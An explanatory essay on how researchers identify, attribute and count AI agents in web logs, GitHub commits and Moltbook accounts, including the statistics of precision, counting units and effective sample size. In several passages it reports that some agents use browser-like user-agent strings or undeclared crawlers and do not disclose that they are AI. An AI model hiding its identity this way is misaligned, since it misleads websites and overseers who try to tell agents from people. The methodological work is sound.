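# Identifying and attributing AI agents in observational field data

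## What must a researcher infer from a platform's logs?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. AI agents now read web pages, contribute code to shared projects and post on social platforms, where they mix with people and with older bots that follow fixed rules. Researchers who study how agents behave in these places, including toward one another, mostly work from observational field data, the records that websites and platforms routinely keep. Nobody designed these records with AI agents in mind, so a study has to start with identification (deciding whether an actor is an AI agent) and attribution (deciding which model, product, developer or operator is behind it).

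A web request is the simplest case. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, pointed nine coding agents and six AI assistants at a documentation site and logged every request that reached the server. One of them was Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic. In a standard server log its visit would look roughly like this (the last field is what Borysenko recorded, and the other values are illustrative):

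```
203.0.113.7 - - [10/Mar/2026:14:02:11 +0000] "GET / HTTP/1.1" 200 12546 "-" "axios/1.8.4"
```

Apache's *Log Files*, the manual page on logging for a common web server, explains such a line field by field. The number at the start is the network (IP) address of the machine that sent the request, or of a proxy in between. The first two hyphens mean that the user's identity on the client machine and the name of a logged-in user are missing. The next fields are the time, the request, a status code (200 means success) and the size of the reply in bytes. The third hyphen means that the client named no referring page. The last field is the user-agent string, in which the client describes itself.

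In this case the description is the name and version of axios, a general-purpose library for making web requests. A price-comparison script could send the same string. A researcher cannot tell from this line whether a language model decided to fetch the page, which model it was, or who set the task. The line also does not show whether the next request from the same address belongs to the same session. Cline and Junie, two other agents in Borysenko's test, come from different developers, but both appeared as "curl/8.4.0", the name and version of a widely used command-line download program.

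Claude Code can be anonymous in other logs, but its commits, which are saved sets of changes to a code project, identify the model by default. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, Claude Code adds a line to the commit message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6", with the name of whichever model is active in the session. Users can reword the line or switch it off. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) used these lines to collect 7.8 million commits by 185,517 authors on GitHub, a large host of code projects. For each commit, they recorded the repository, the times, the logins and email addresses of the author and committer, the message and the Claude model.

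Even this fuller record has gaps. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that a commit preserves the final output of an agent's work. It usually lacks the prompt that started the work and any sign of how closely a person supervised it.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's structure helps explain why the two records differ so much. An agent combines a model, which by itself only produces text, with a harness (also called a scaffold or framework), the software that gives the model information about its surroundings and carries out its actions. Robbes and colleagues describe a loop in which the harness sends the task to the model and checks the reply for tool calls, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs those calls, sometimes after asking the user for permission, adds the results to the conversation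 and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model indicates that it has finished. In the log line above, "axios" is a trace of the harness, because the model does not access the network itself.

An agent also has instructions. Some come with the product, some are in files that the harness loads at the start, and some describe the current task. To act on a platform, the agent usually needs an account or other credentials, such as an access key. It also has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its task. One operator may have many instances, or running copies, at once.

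These parts combine freely. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a system's developers can include both those who trained the model and those who built the scaffolding, and that instances of the same system can behave differently when they have different tools and prompts. It therefore helps to distinguish the model developer, which trained the model, from the agent developer, which built the harness or product. The distinction matters in practice because many products rely on the same few model families. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

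### Four kinds of log

Web server logs hold one line per request. Some sites also capture the underlying network traffic, including the opening message of an encrypted connection. The structure of that message depends on the software that sent it. Sites can also run scripts inside the page that record clicks, scrolling and properties of the visitor's browser.

Records of a single visit can be spread across all of these. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) built their own test sites to collect network packets, server logs and browser properties. They used a unique code on each page to link the visit to the browser data. They then matched the browser data to the server log by address, user-agent string and cookie, within a two-minute window, and the server log to the packets by address and port number, within five minutes. This gave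 them 1,383 visits with linked records. Most field studies rely on existing logs, which lack such a page code.

Another weakness of in-page records is that they exist only if the visitor's software runs the page's scripts. Seven of the nine coding agents in Borysenko's test did not run them. They fetched the page with one to four plain requests, which left none of the usual records of clicks, searches and page views. A researcher with only the in-page record would conclude that nobody had visited.

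Platform account records can describe an agent's account in detail but omit the model and harness that run it. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a convenient example because outsiders have copied much of it. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) holds 175,886 agent profiles and about 2.6 million posts. For each profile, it lists fields for a description, follower counts, a reputation score, timestamps, a picture and whether an owner has claimed the account. It lists no field for the model or the harness. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that the prompts that configure each Moltbook agent are also hidden from outside observers.

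Code repositories, unlike most platforms, can show researchers some of an agent's instructions. Many projects publish a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells agents how to work there. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found at least one of these two files in 26.3% of them. Such a file shows that a project has prepared for agents, but not that an agent wrote any particular commit. The file is also only part of what the model receives. For example, Claude Code has an internal system prompt that Anthropic does not publish.

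The table sets the parts of an agent against the logs in which they may leave a trace.

| Part | Web server log | In-page events | Platform account | Code repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No field for it | No field for it | No field for it on Moltbook | Sometimes named in a commit message |
| Harness | User-agent string, other request headers, order of requests | Browser properties, clicks and typing | Rarely visible | Commit messages, branch names, configuration files |
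| Instructions | None | None | Usually hidden | Instruction files; the text of an issue, where someone assigned it to the agent |
| Account or credentials | Login name, if the site requires one | Session cookie | Account name and history | Author's login and email |
| Operator | IP address, if the agent runs on the operator's own machine | As for the server log | Owner details, on some platforms | Often the commit's main author |

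### Three inferences

Identification can be hard even on a platform built for agents. *Behind the Prompt* treats every poster on Moltbook as an AI agent and describes their identity as verified, because owners claim the accounts through Twitter/X. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), an analysis of 61 days of the same site, argues instead that the data cannot show whether a given account is autonomous, human-directed or operated by a person. The second reading is safer, because a claim through Twitter/X ties an account to an owner, who could still be writing the posts.

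A researcher can attribute an agent at several levels, including the model, the product and the person who ran it. A commit by Claude Code may reveal the model, the product and the person's login, but a request marked "axios/1.8.4" doesn't reliably reveal any of them. A study should therefore state which level it has attributed, since evidence about the harness often doesn't identify the model.

Whether several agents share a source is a separate matter again. Two accounts may plainly belong to one operator although nobody knows who that is or which model they run on. The reverse also happens, as with Cline and Junie, which looked alike in the user-agent field and had different developers. (All of this presupposes a decision about what to count as one agent, whether an account, a session or something else.)

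Studies of AI systems interacting with one another need all three inferences. Suppose two accounts keep endorsing each other's posts. One of them may be a person. Both may be agents that a single operator has told to cooperate. Or they may be agents that belong to unconnected operators but run on the same model, and so respond alike to the same material. Only the third case is evidence of how separately run agents treat each other, because the first involves a person and the second involves a single operator.

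The difference matters, according to Chan and colleagues, because agents built on the same components could share vulnerabilities and failure modes, while agents that react to one another could create feedback loops, as automated trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Shared models are also common enough that researchers need to check for them every time. If agents were divided evenly among three model families, about one in three random pairs would share a family, and any uneven split would raise that proportion.

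The evidence for these inferences comes in a handful of kinds:

- self-declaration, meaning any mark by which an agent or its operator says that it is an agent, such as a user-agent string or a line in a commit message
- agent identifiers and signed requests, which attach an identity to an agent's actions
- network and browser fingerprints, meaning combinations of technical features that tend to distinguish one kind of client from another
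- the style of the code or text an agent contributes
- the timing of its actions
- its behaviour, such as how it moves through a page or which choices it makes

Researchers often combine several signals. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for instance, uses request timing, features of the encrypted connection, request headers and interaction with the page.

### How to score a method

Any method for identifying agents can miss some agents and wrongly label other actors as agents. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of agents that the method labels as agents. The false positive rate is the share of non-agents that it labels as agents. Precision is the share of actors labelled as agents that are agents. To measure any of these, researchers need ground truth, meaning labels they know to be correct from evidence independent of the method being tested.

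*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) used a test set of 600 web page visits, of which 216 were by agents, 360 by rule-following bots and 24 by people. One classifier labelled 47 of the bot visits as agents and misclassified none of the people. Its false positive rate was therefore 47 out of 384 non-agents, or about 12%. Even if it identified all 216 agents, its precision was at most 216 out of 263, or 82%.

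Two other measures, F1 and AUC, appear throughout this literature. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. When a method chooses among several classes, such as possible models, macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight. AUC applies to classifiers that give each actor a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random agent above a random non-agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

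Results also depend on whether the test is closed-set, with every case from a class in the training data, or open-set, with some cases from new classes. A good method should flag those new cases as unfamiliar. Field data are nearly always open-set. Robbes and colleagues counted about a dozen coding agents in early 2025 and about three dozen by that autumn.

The measure that matters most for reading a field study is usually precision, and precision depends heavily on how common agents are. Write p for prevalence (the true share of actors that are agents), T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. Then:

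precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The numerator is the share of all actors that are agents and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all actors that are flagged but are not agents.

If 100 of a site's 10,000 actors (1%) are agents, a method that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 90 agents and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 flagged actors are agents, a precision of about 15%. A researcher who treated the flagged actors as agents and described their behaviour would mostly be describing people and ordinary bots.

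In a laboratory test where half the cases were agents, the same method would have a precision of about 95% and an F1 of 0.92, compared with an F1 of 0.26 on the site. AUC would not reveal this difference because it does not depend on prevalence. The classifier from *Proof-of-Agentness* would also be less precise where agents are rarer. Agents made up 36% of its test visits, and at a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of at most 8%.

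For the method in the worked example to reach 90% precision on that site, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, or one non-agent in a thousand. Researchers seldom know p in advance, and it is often the number they are trying to estimate, so they need correction formulas to calculate prevalence from the flagged share.

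## What should be counted as one AI agent?

A statement such as "1% of a site's actors are agents" depends on what the researcher counts as one actor. Suppose a developer uses Claude Code in three sessions under one GitHub account and makes 40 commits. In one session, the agent starts two sub-agents to search the code under its direction. Depending on the research question, a researcher could correctly count 40 actions, five instances (three sessions and two sub-agents), one account, one product or one operator.

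The table lists the main candidates. A harness deployment is one installed copy of a harness, with its own settings, memory files and credentials.

| Unit | Question it suits | How it can miscount |
|---|---|---|
| Action (request, post, commit) | How much of a platform's activity comes from agents? | A few very active agents can dominate the total |
| Session or instance | Why did this agent do what it did? | One long-lived agent can become thousands of instances |
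| Account | What do other users of the platform see and respond to? | One operator can hold many accounts, and many operators can share one |
| Harness deployment | How does a persistent agent change over time? | One deployment can use several accounts, and platforms seldom see it |
| Agent product | Which tools do people use? | It merges copies with different models and instructions |
| Model version | Does a behaviour come from the model? | Logs often omit it, and one agent can use several models |
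| Model developer | How far do agents depend on a few companies? | It merges models that may behave quite differently |
| Operator | How many people or organisations are making separate decisions? | It merges agents with different tasks, and one person can use several identities |

### Accounts that hold more or less than one agent

Most studies count accounts because platforms record accounts. On GitHub, this can go wrong in two opposite ways. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) explains that Copilot and Devin act through dedicated bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests (proposed changes to a project) through the account of the developer who launched them.

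One bot account can stand for many agents. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified Copilot's commits by a single author account and found 27,179 of them in 697 repositories. Counting accounts would attribute all of these commits to one agent. Claude Code's commits, by contrast, appear under the same login as the developer's own, so a researcher who labels the whole account as an agent credits the agent with the person's work. The commit is a safer unit for shared accounts like these.

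An account can also keep its name while the agent behind it changes. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that one OpenClaw agent may use several language models. If an owner replaces one model with another, the account's history continues with no sign of the change, and a researcher studying how agents develop over time could mistake the replacement for learning. Where the change is visible, as it is in Claude Code's commit lines, the researcher can split the account's history at that date and treat the two parts as different model versions.

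### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The number of registered agents can far exceed the number of people who own them. At the end of January 2026, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz, the security company that found the platform's database open to anyone, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that these had only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so a short program could have created millions of accounts. It also could not check whether a registered "agent" was an AI system.

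The average of 88 accounts per owner may also be misleading, because most registered accounts seem to have been inactive. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected every post and some of the comments from the platform's first two weeks and found 55,932 accounts that had posted or commented. The profile data listed 18,651 owner accounts on Twitter/X. If those owners had all the active accounts between them, each had about three on average. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 120,811 accounts that had posted over 40 days.

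The number of owners also doesn't exactly match the number of operators. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link between an agent and a human operator as optional, so some accounts may have no recorded owner. One person can also hold several Twitter/X accounts. Li found that 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, which suggests that people may have created them just for Moltbook.

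Activity was even more concentrated than ownership. Up to 5 February, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person controlled all four. But the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of a typical account, and Li accepts that this could point to several operators. Either way, a study that weighted every comment equally would get about a third of its evidence on how Moltbook agents comment from four accounts.

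### The instance as a unit

An account can be too coarse a unit even when it has one owner and one model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning identifiers to instances of AI systems. It defines an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, which in practice is roughly one chat session.

One argument for counting each session as a separate agent is that sessions of the same system can behave differently even when their instructions are the same. An attacker may have hijacked one session, or it may have malfunctioned. Someone dealing with a session, or investigating harm it caused, needs to know what happened in that session. Other sessions are normally irrelevant because they cannot affect it, unless the two interact or both change something they share, such as a bank account. Counting by user account would combine all of one user's sessions,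 and counting by system name would combine the sessions of all its users.

Chan and colleagues also work through the awkward cases:

- If a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer and then continues from both versions, there are two instances with a shared past.
- If software combines two instances into a new system, the combination is a third instance, because the originals can carry on separately.
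- If a user reopens a saved session, it should probably keep its old identifier.
- If the model underneath changes, the part of the identifier that names the system should change as well.

Each sub-agent gets its own identifier, linked to the agent that created it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent directs several sub-agents to make scam phone calls, possibly through different companies' systems. Each sub-agent is a separate instance, but the links let investigators trace the calls back to the original agent and its user. A researcher with these links could report both the number of instances and the number of "families" they belong to.

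Counting by instance measures how much people use agents more than how many agents there are. Someone who opens ten chats a day creates 3,650 instances in a year. Persistent agents make the count harder to define. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, OpenClaw's scheduler wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. One Moltbook account could therefore amount to 48 instances a day if each waking starts a fresh session, or to one agent if the memory files carried between sessions make it a single continuing agent. The working definition in *IDs for AI Systems* doesn't take memory into account, so researchers studying persistent agents have to choose and state their own rule.

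Outside observers also rarely see where an instance begins and ends. Even the company that runs the model can miss it, for example when a user feeds the output of two sessions into their own software. For now, the instance is a practical unit mainly for researchers who have a developer's or operator's logs.

### Why accounts with one operator are not independent

The choice of unit also affects how much evidence a study has. Accounts that belong to one operator tend to act alike, because they often share a model, a prompt and a schedule. When the operator edits the prompt, all the accounts may change their behavior on the same day. A researcher can therefore learn much less about agents in general from a hundred such accounts than from a hundred accounts with separate operators.

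A standard formula gives the size of the loss:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of accounts and m is the number of accounts per operator. The within-operator correlation, r, measures how alike one operator's accounts are in the behaviour under study. At r = 0 they are no more alike than accounts with different operators, and at r = 1 they are identical.

If 1,000 accounts belong to 10 operators, with 100 accounts each, and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Dividing 1,000 by 30.7 gives about 33, so the study has as much information as it would get from 33 unrelated accounts. If half of the accounts do something, the usual 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, whereas a researcher who treated the accounts as independent would report 3 points.

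Collecting more accounts from the same operators barely increases the effective sample size. With 10,000 accounts from the same 10 operators, it would still be about 33. Spreading the original 1,000 accounts over 100 operators would raise it to about 270. The formula assumes that every operator has the same number of accounts. When a few operators hold most of them, as seems likely on Moltbook, the true effective sample size is lower.

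The value of r has to come from data. Russo measured the equivalent correlation between pull requests in the same repository. For the time a project takes to accept or close an agent's pull request, it was 0.39 after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and which agent made it. The sample had 25,841 pull requests in 392 repositories, about 66 per repository. With these figures, the formula gives an effective sample size of around 980, and the real one would be smaller because some repositories received far more pull requests than others.

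A shared platform can also make accounts statistically dependent, even when their operators differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how Moltbook agents regularly download and follow the same instruction file from the platform. After the platform redesigned that file at the start of March 2026, the daily number of posts fell by half. Accounts with unrelated owners had changed their behaviour together because of the shared file, not because they influenced one another. Grouping accounts by operator does not correct for this. A study that compares behaviour before and after such a change has in effect one observation, however many accounts it covers.

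### How the unit changes a result

Studies of coding agents offer the clearest comparisons, because the same data can be counted by commit, by pull request or by repository. In the most recent period that Horikawa and colleagues studied, commits with Claude Code's signature made up 5% of all commits but appeared in 906 of 1,226 repositories, or 74%. These figures come from the same records, but they would seem to conflict if they were reported separately as "agents write 5% of commits" and "agents are active in three quarters of projects". The repository figure is high partly because the study included only repositories where at least one coding agent had opened a pull request.

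*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap in a broader sample. It found at least one trace of a coding agent, such as a configuration file or a signed commit, in 26% of older projects and 72% of projects created after August 2025. The median project's share of AI-assisted commits was lower, close to 10% in the older group and 30% in the newer one. The repository count measures how many projects have used an agent at least once, and the commit share measures how heavily they rely on one.

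The unit of counting can reverse a finding. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines whether developers change code from Devin sooner than code written by people. When each line was counted once, a line from Devin was about 10% less likely than a human line to be changed at any given moment. Devin's code was 19% more likely to be changed when each pull request was counted once, and 56% more likely when each block of adjacent lines was counted once.

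Most of the difference came from one pull request. It contained 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin code in the study, and developers later changed fewer than 5% of those lines. Counting by line gives this pull request more weight than hundreds of ordinary ones.

Rahman and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring dependence. They first treated all 644,177 lines as independent and got a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.008 for the Devin estimate. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together, the standard error rose to 0.38, almost 50 times as large. Of the three estimates above, only the one for blocks of lines was still statistically significant.

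Pooling different products can also mislead. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) examined whether projects accept an agent's pull request more often when it carries a co-author line. Across all agents, pull requests with the line were accepted less often. Within most individual products they were accepted more often, by 41 percentage points for Copilot and 34 for Devin. The pooled result differed because Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, had a high acceptance rate and almost never used the line. There was no clear difference between pull requests by the same agent in the same repository, so the large advantages within products were probably due to differences between repositories.

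### When the right unit is hidden

Studies often cannot observe the unit they want to count. For example, someone who wants to know how many independent operators are active on Moltbook has only accounts and an imperfect list of owners. It is best to report both counts and say whether each is likely to be too high or too low. The number of active accounts is an upper bound on the number of operators, provided that no account has more than one operator. The number of owners is a closer estimate, but it is too high if people hold several Twitter/X accounts and too low if some operators never claimed their agents.

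Grouping accounts by base name gives a rough estimate of the number of operators. Of the 22,020 accounts that Li found in the first part of the study, 6,823 belonged to 1,448 groups that each shared a base name, such as 133 accounts called "moltify" with different endings. Counting each group as one operator would reduce the total to 16,645. This would combine some unrelated operators, since one group consists of 125 accounts with the base name "Gpt", which many people could have chosen. It would also fail to link accounts whose operator gave them unrelated names, as with the four heavy commenters. Better methods for linking accounts exist, but their counts would still be estimates and should be reported with a range.

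The same approach works for sample size when r is unknown. With equal numbers of accounts per operator, the effective sample size lies between the number of operators (if r = 1) and the number of accounts (if r = 0), or between 10 and 1,000 in the example above. If a finding holds at the lower end, the exact value of r doesn't matter much. If it holds only at the upper end, researchers should state that the finding assumes independent accounts.

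It also helps to state what share of the data comes from the largest account, operator or contribution, and to repeat the analysis without it. In Rahman and colleagues' line-by-line analysis, Devin's code was an estimated 10% less likely to be changed when the one giant pull request was included, but 42% more likely when it was removed, although neither estimate was statistically significant.

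## How complete and reliable are agents' own declarations?

The quickest way to find AI agents in field data is to search for those that declare themselves, and most large studies of coding agents start this way. The results depend on who controls each kind of declaration and whether it appears by default.

| Form | Example | Who controls it | Is it on by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | "ChatGPT-User" in a server log | Whoever writes or configures the client software | Most requests carry one, but it often names only a browser or a download library |
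| Published IP ranges | A list of addresses on a developer's website | The agent developer | No, the developer has to publish them |
| Dedicated bot account | A pull request from "devin-ai-integration[bot]" | The agent developer | Yes for Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules |
| Branch name | A working copy of the code whose name starts with "codex/" | The harness, though anyone can type the same prefix | Usual for Codex, Copilot and Cursor |
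| Commit trailer (a line in a fixed format at the end of the message) | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | The harness, then the user, who can often change it | Yes in Claude Code; varies elsewhere |
| Platform label | A "codex" tag on a pull request | The harness or the project's maintainers | Common for Codex, rare for most others |

Outsiders cannot easily imitate a bot account or a published address, because they would need the developer's credentials or network. The other forms of declaration are plain text that anyone can write.

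Each product also tends to favour one or two of these forms. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for known marks on 20 October 2025 and recorded approximate numbers of matches. The table gives each agent's most common name or email address in commits, next to its branch prefix.

| Agent | Matches in commits | Matches for branch prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.7 million | 20,700 |
| Codex | 305 | 2.1 million |
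| Copilot | 190,000 | 338,000 |
| Cursor | 206,000 | 209,000 |
| Devin | 14,800 | 49,800 |

A researcher who searched only commits would think that hardly anyone used Codex, and one who searched only branches would rank Claude Code below Devin. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their study of 7.8 million commits because their rules could not identify its commits.

Searching for every known mark helps, but some agent use leaves none. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with other signs of a coding agent had no agent marks in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it. Others had files instructing the agent not to sign its commits under any circumstances. Configuration files are also incomplete evidence, because about 20% of projects with such files keep all of them out of the shared repository.

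### Disclosure by general-purpose agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the main survey of agents that browse the web or run business tasks. According to its *Further Details* page, the compilers used language models to find 95 candidates and kept the 30 that were publicly available, worked with little oversight across many kinds of task, and had either a large audience or a major developer.

Seven of the compilers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents from public information as of 31 December 2025, and a second person reviewed every entry. The compilers did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

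Staufer and colleagues report that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling end users or third parties by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges that websites could use to recognise them. Six explicitly used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their requests looked much like a person's. At least 17 neither published stable identifiers nor explicitly imitated ordinary browser traffic in this way. One agent, ChatGPT Agent, also signed its requests cryptographically, which gives stronger evidence of identity than a name.

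These counts describe what developers document, which can differ from actual traffic. An agent may declare itself even though its developer never documented this, and some of a developer's traffic may not carry the name it published. For example, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser agent, publishes user-agent strings for its crawler and for visits on a user's behalf. But Staufer and colleagues note that the network company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers with generic strings, and that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

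Many agents on business platforms reach the web through outside scraping services or search interfaces, so a site's log may record the service instead of the agent.

The index also excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and its figures are almost a year old. Borysenko's more recent server test suggests the same pattern among coding agents, several of which identified themselves by the names of general-purpose download software.

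### How the AIDev dataset labels agents

Many studies of coding agents take their labels from AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the dataset with 456,535 pull requests by five agents, collected up to 22 June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later edition, which runs to 1 August 2025 and has 932,791 pull requests.

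The original search used a different rule for each agent:

- **Codex:** the branch name starts with "codex/".
- **Copilot:** the branch name starts with "copilot/" and the account is Copilot's own.
- **Cursor:** the branch name starts with "cursor/".
- **Devin:** the author is Devin's bot account.
- **Claude Code:** the text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

The rules differ because Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, while Claude Code usually works through the developer's account. The search for Claude Code therefore had to rely on the trailer.

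*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined the AIDev pull requests from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. It found the trailer in all 458 Claude Code pull requests and in 0.2% of those by other agents. AIDev labels a pull request as Claude Code's only if it has the trailer, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how often Claude Code's users keep it. If a user switches the trailer off, the pull request is left out of the Claude Code group, so researchers can't use AIDev to estimate how much Claude Code activity it misses.

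Ghaleb says that AIDev recognises Cursor by the identity attached to its commits and Codex by its connection to the platform, but the searches published by Li and colleagues use branch names for both. Li and colleagues' version is more likely to be right for the original dataset, because they built it and only 92.5% of the Cursor pull requests have the commit identity that Ghaleb mentions.

The rules also affect which products appear popular. Codex accounts for 90% of the pull requests in AIDev's first edition and Claude Code for 0.3%. But Robbes and colleagues, who also looked at files and commits, found that Claude Code had the highest adoption of any coding agent later in 2025. One reason for the difference is that Claude Code's workflow did not include opening pull requests until 29 September 2025. AIDev's shares show which agents open recognisable pull requests, and are a poor guide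 to which agents people use.

Even products that reliably declare themselves may do so at different stages of the work. Copilot tends to open a draft pull request early and revise it in public, while Codex users tend to revise in private first. As of October 2025, projects had accepted 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's, but excluding drafts raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%. A researcher who ignored this difference in timing could easily take Copilot's lower overall rate as a sign of poor code.

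Later studies combine more marks. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) accepts an account name as evidence only if the vendor clearly controls the account. For agents that work through users' accounts, it requires distinctive text, such as Claude Code's trailer or a link to a Codex session. It identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents this way.

Text rules can produce false matches when one agent quotes another's trailer. The same study found that only 98 of about 4.1 million review entries matched more than one agent, so this error is rare. But this check would not catch a person who quotes a trailer, because that text would match only one agent.

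### What a "human" label means

AIDev also includes a comparison group of pull requests labelled as human. Ghaleb searched the text of 6,618 of them and found explicit signs of AI agents in 334, or 5.0%. The signs included trailers that named a tool, "Generated with" lines and links to agent sessions. Ghaleb did not count ordinary co-author and sign-off lines because people also use them. Including them would have roughly tripled the figure.

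The 5% is best read as a minimum for agent involvement, because it leaves out developers who removed their agent's marks or whose agent never added any. Agents also may not have written all of the code in those 334 pull requests, since a trailer does not show how the work was divided.

In some cases, researchers cannot tell from the record whether AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's signature, so a dataset built on signatures would label them all as human.

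A more accurate name for this group would be "no recognised agent mark". Researchers can also make the group cleaner by excluding doubtful cases. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) counts a pull request as human only if it comes from an ordinary user account and has no marker of an AI tool in its title, description or branch name. It excludes any pull request that fits neither its agent rules nor its human rules. These rules keep visibly marked work out of the human group, but they still count unsigned agent work as human.

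### When a default setting changes

Most users probably keep the default settings, so a vendor can change the number of declared agents by changing a default, even if people work the same way as before. Horikawa and colleagues point to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, where the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Cursor lets both users and administrators switch off its commit trailer, so one administrator could remove it from many developers' commits at once.

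The effect can be large. Suppose that developers make 10,000 commits a month with an agent's help. If the trailer is off by default and 5% of commits come from people who switch it on, a researcher will count 500. If the next release turns it on and 80% of commits keep it, the count will rise to 8,000. The chart would show a sixteenfold increase in agent use, although nothing had changed except the setting. (The figures are invented, and nobody has published the real shares for the Visual Studio Code releases in the studies discussed here.)

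Changes in a product's workflow can also distort counts of an agent's activity. Copilot often starts its work with a commit called "Initial plan", and this line may survive when a project combines several commits into one. Horikawa and colleagues identified Copilot's commits by its account and found that the share with this line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April, before recovering. A researcher who relied on the line to find Copilot would have counted about two-thirds fewer commits in April than in February, even if Copilot had made the same number in both months.

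A mark's meaning can also change. AGENTS.md began as the standard instruction file for Codex, but many other agents now read it. A count of "Codex projects" based on this file would keep growing as other products adopted it.

When agents' declarations jump suddenly, researchers can compare the timing with the vendor's release dates. They can also check whether marks that a new default setting doesn't affect changed at the same time. If commit trailers increase tenfold in a week while branch names and bot accounts stay level, a change in the default is a likelier explanation than a rise in agent use.

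### Borrowed names

Declarations can also be false. A website's robots.txt file lists which pages automated visitors may fetch, and many sites give well-known search crawlers more access than other bots. Operators of those other bots therefore have a reason to use a name such as Googlebot, Google's search crawler, and can do so by changing one line in their software.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, looked for such impostors in about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their institution. They had no list of genuine visits, so they checked which network each request came from. Each large network on the internet has a number that identifies the organisation running it. If more than 90% of a bot's visits came from one network, they treated visits under the same name from other networks as possibly false.

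Eighteen bots were flagged for suspicious visits, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect web data. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits looked suspicious, or about 0.4%. For Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search company Baidu, 381 of 15,132 did, or 2.5%.

These numbers may be too low. Kim and colleagues note that their institution already blocked some impostors by checking addresses against lists of known crawlers, so those visits may never have reached the logs. The 90% rule would also miss impostors that made up a fifth of a bot's visits, because no single network would then reach 90%. It would also miss an impostor on the same network as the real bot. This could happen with ClaudeBot, because most of its visits came from an Amazon network and Amazon rents servers to the public.

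Other features of the method push the estimate up. The networks flagged as suspicious for AhrefsBot, a marketing crawler, include one named after Ahrefs, the company that runs it, and those flagged for Microsoft's Bing crawler include one that belongs to Microsoft. Visits from these two networks were probably genuine. Most of the networks flagged for Baidu's crawler, Baiduspider, are Chinese telecom networks, which Baidu could well use itself.

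The study mainly concerns crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, so its rates do not transfer directly to AI agents. But any agent with a recognisable user-agent string can be impersonated in the same way, and the incentive to do so will grow if websites start to give known agents better access. Websites can check requests against published IP ranges, since a request that uses an agent's name from outside its developer's range is probably false. Based on the index's figures, they could do this for only seven of the 30 agents.

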